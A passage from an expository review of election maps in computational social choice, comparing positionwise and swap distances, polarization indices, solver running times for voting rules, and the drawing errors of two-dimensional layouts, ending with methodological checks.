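An election at 10% of the largest swap distance from AN has s = T/20, so its polarization is at least 0.8. The high correlations show that the three indices summarise the swap map well, but they are not independent evidence that the swap distance captures what matters about elections.

The study tested these correlations only under the swap distance. Under the positionwise distance, polarization is harder to predict near UN, because the two-party electorate is at distance 0 from UN but is much more polarized. For other elections, the choice of distance seems to matter less. Both studies find that Conitzer's single-peaked model is closer to AN and Walsh's is closer to ID.

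Like DAP, *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) compares elections by their index values, but in its elections voters mark the candidates they approve of instead of ranking them. Most of the real elections in the study have very low polarization, and on average they have much more diversity than agreement. The paper notes that real elections with ranked votes appeared in a similar region of a 2025 map, which suggests that low polarization is not specific to ranked ballots. But because the indices determine an election's place on the map, the map cannot be used to test how well they predict that place.

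### Winners' scores and running times

Researchers also use maps to choose test elections and display results. Szufa and colleagues cite a survey of more than 160 papers, in which about half of the studies of ranked votes used only one source of elections. They offer a more varied collection of 480 generated elections, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters. They then colour the positionwise map by the result of each experiment.

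The Borda winner's score changes smoothly across this map because the position matrix determines all Borda scores. If two elections are at positionwise distance d, measured per voter, their winners' Borda scores per voter differ by at most d/2. The absolute changes in the candidates' scores add up to at most d, and the gains must equal the losses, so no candidate's score changes by more than d/2.

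The Copeland rule, which gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win and half a point for each tie, has no such guarantee. The winner scored at least 90 out of 99 in 449 of the 480 elections, so the winner's score varies little across the map. But elections with and without a Condorcet winner often lie next to each other, and a distance based on head-to-head counts would suit this question better.

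Another experiment measured how long an integer-programming solver takes to find the winners under two rules that are hard to compute, the Dodgson rule and Harmonic Borda. Harmonic Borda elects the committee with the lowest total score over all voters. Each voter's score is the number of candidates they rank above their favourite committee member, plus half the number they rank above their second-favourite member, a third of the number above their third-favourite, and so on. The table gives the average solving times in seconds.

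| Model | Harmonic Borda | Dodgson |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 156 | 251 |
| Single-peaked on a circle | 22 | 230 |
| Points on a sphere | 127 | 231 |
| Points on a higher-dimensional sphere | 1,614 | 232 |
| Group-separable, caterpillar | 45 | 513 |
| Single-peaked (Walsh) | 4 | 281 |
| Urn | 11 | 30 |

Szufa and colleagues conclude that position on the map is highly meaningful for Harmonic Borda, because all the hardest elections lie near UN. But easy elections lie there too, since the first four models in the table are all close to UN and their average solving times range from 22 to 1,614 seconds. A few extreme cases, including one election that took five hours, inflate the largest average, but impartial culture still takes seven times as long as preferences on a circle. Being far from UN therefore suggests that an election is quick to solve, but being near UN is little help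 in predicting how long it will take.

The swap distance separates impartial culture from preferences on a circle much better, so it might predict these running times more accurately. Nobody has tested this on the same elections, because exact swap distances are infeasible to compute with 100 candidates. They can be computed with eight or ten candidates, but the running times may then be too short to be informative.

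The Dodgson rule takes about four minutes to compute for most elections, wherever they lie on the map, but about twice as long for caterpillar elections. Szufa and colleagues argue that the map helped them notice this, because caterpillar elections lie in an area with no others, which gives researchers a reason to include them. That reason depends on the distance, since the positionwise and swap maps in *Map of Elections* place caterpillar elections differently relative to AN. A researcher looking for gaps in a swap map might therefore choose different test elections.

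Once the elections have been chosen, average times for each model do not depend on any distance. Neither do the results of an experiment with the Chamberlin–Courant rule, though the map displays them. This rule chooses a committee so that voters' favourite members rank as high as possible in their votes. One fast method adds members one at a time, while another starts with all the candidates and removes them one at a time. On urn elections, the first method's committees scored 2.38 times the optimum on average and the second's 1.19 times, where lower is better.

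Researchers still use maps for such experiments. For example, *Query-Based Committee Selection* (2026) colours elections on a map by how well committee rules perform when voters are asked only a limited number of questions.

### Errors from drawing in two dimensions

Even with a perfect distance measure, a flat map can distort the distances between elections. For example, ten elections that are all equally far apart cannot be drawn that way on a plane. Szufa and colleagues mostly use the Kamada–Kawai algorithm, which treats elections as points joined by springs and sets each spring's natural length by the distance between the two elections it joins.

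They measured the drawing error in three ways. The first is the correlation between the positionwise distances and the distances on the map. The second is distortion, which is the larger of a pair's two distances divided by the smaller, after both kinds of distance are scaled so that ID and UN are 1 apart. The third is the share of cases in which the map correctly shows which of two elections is closer to a third. The table gives averages over ten datasets of each size.

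| Candidates | Correlation | Average distortion | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.966 | 1.26 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.969 | 1.26 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.974 | 1.21 | 92% |

Much of the distortion comes from pairs of elections that are very close together. On the main map with 100 candidates, the average distortion is 1.16 when pairs closer than 10% of the ID–UN distance are excluded, ranging from 1.07 for impartial culture to 1.29 for urn elections. Individual errors can be far larger. For example, on the map of expected frequency matrices, the distance between the Walsh matrix and the nearest Mallows matrix is wrong by a factor of almost 8.

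On average, the choice of distance seems to matter more than how the map is drawn. The correlation between positionwise and swap distances was 0.745 in an earlier sample with ten candidates, while the correlation between positionwise distances and distances on the drawn map was 0.969. Squaring these correlations gives an unexplained variance of 44% for the first pair and 6% for the second. If both correlations applied to the same elections, the correlation between distances on the map and swap distances could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.89.

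The two errors also need different remedies. One can find drawing errors by checking the original distances, as Szufa and colleagues did for their observations about the models. Redrawing the map with another algorithm can also help, but it cannot separate two different elections whose distance is zero.

### What to check before relying on one distance

The most useful test of a distance is to construct two elections that clearly differ in the property under study and compute the distance between them. For example, the two-party electorate and UN differ in polarization, but their positionwise distance is 0, which rules out that distance as a measure of partisan division. If a property can be computed from the votes, as Borda scores and majority cycles can, computing it is safer than inferring it from an election's place on the map.

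Interpreting small distances also requires a baseline. Before naming the model closest to a real election, an analyst should generate elections of the same size from each candidate model and measure their distances from that model's matrix. If the real election's distances to two models differ by much less than this variation, the difference is weak grounds for choosing one.

If the conclusion depends on which elections are nearest, part of the analysis is worth repeating with the swap distance. Faliszewski and colleagues note that studies using exact swap distances have been limited to about 10 candidates and 100 voters, but many political elections are no larger than that after preparation. Reducing the number of candidates can alone change the result, so the analyst should compute both distances on the same reduced elections. For incomplete votes, the analyst should also repeat the random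 completion several times and try a distance that accepts ties. Otherwise, it is easy to confuse the effect of changing the distance with the effect of changing how unranked candidates are treated.
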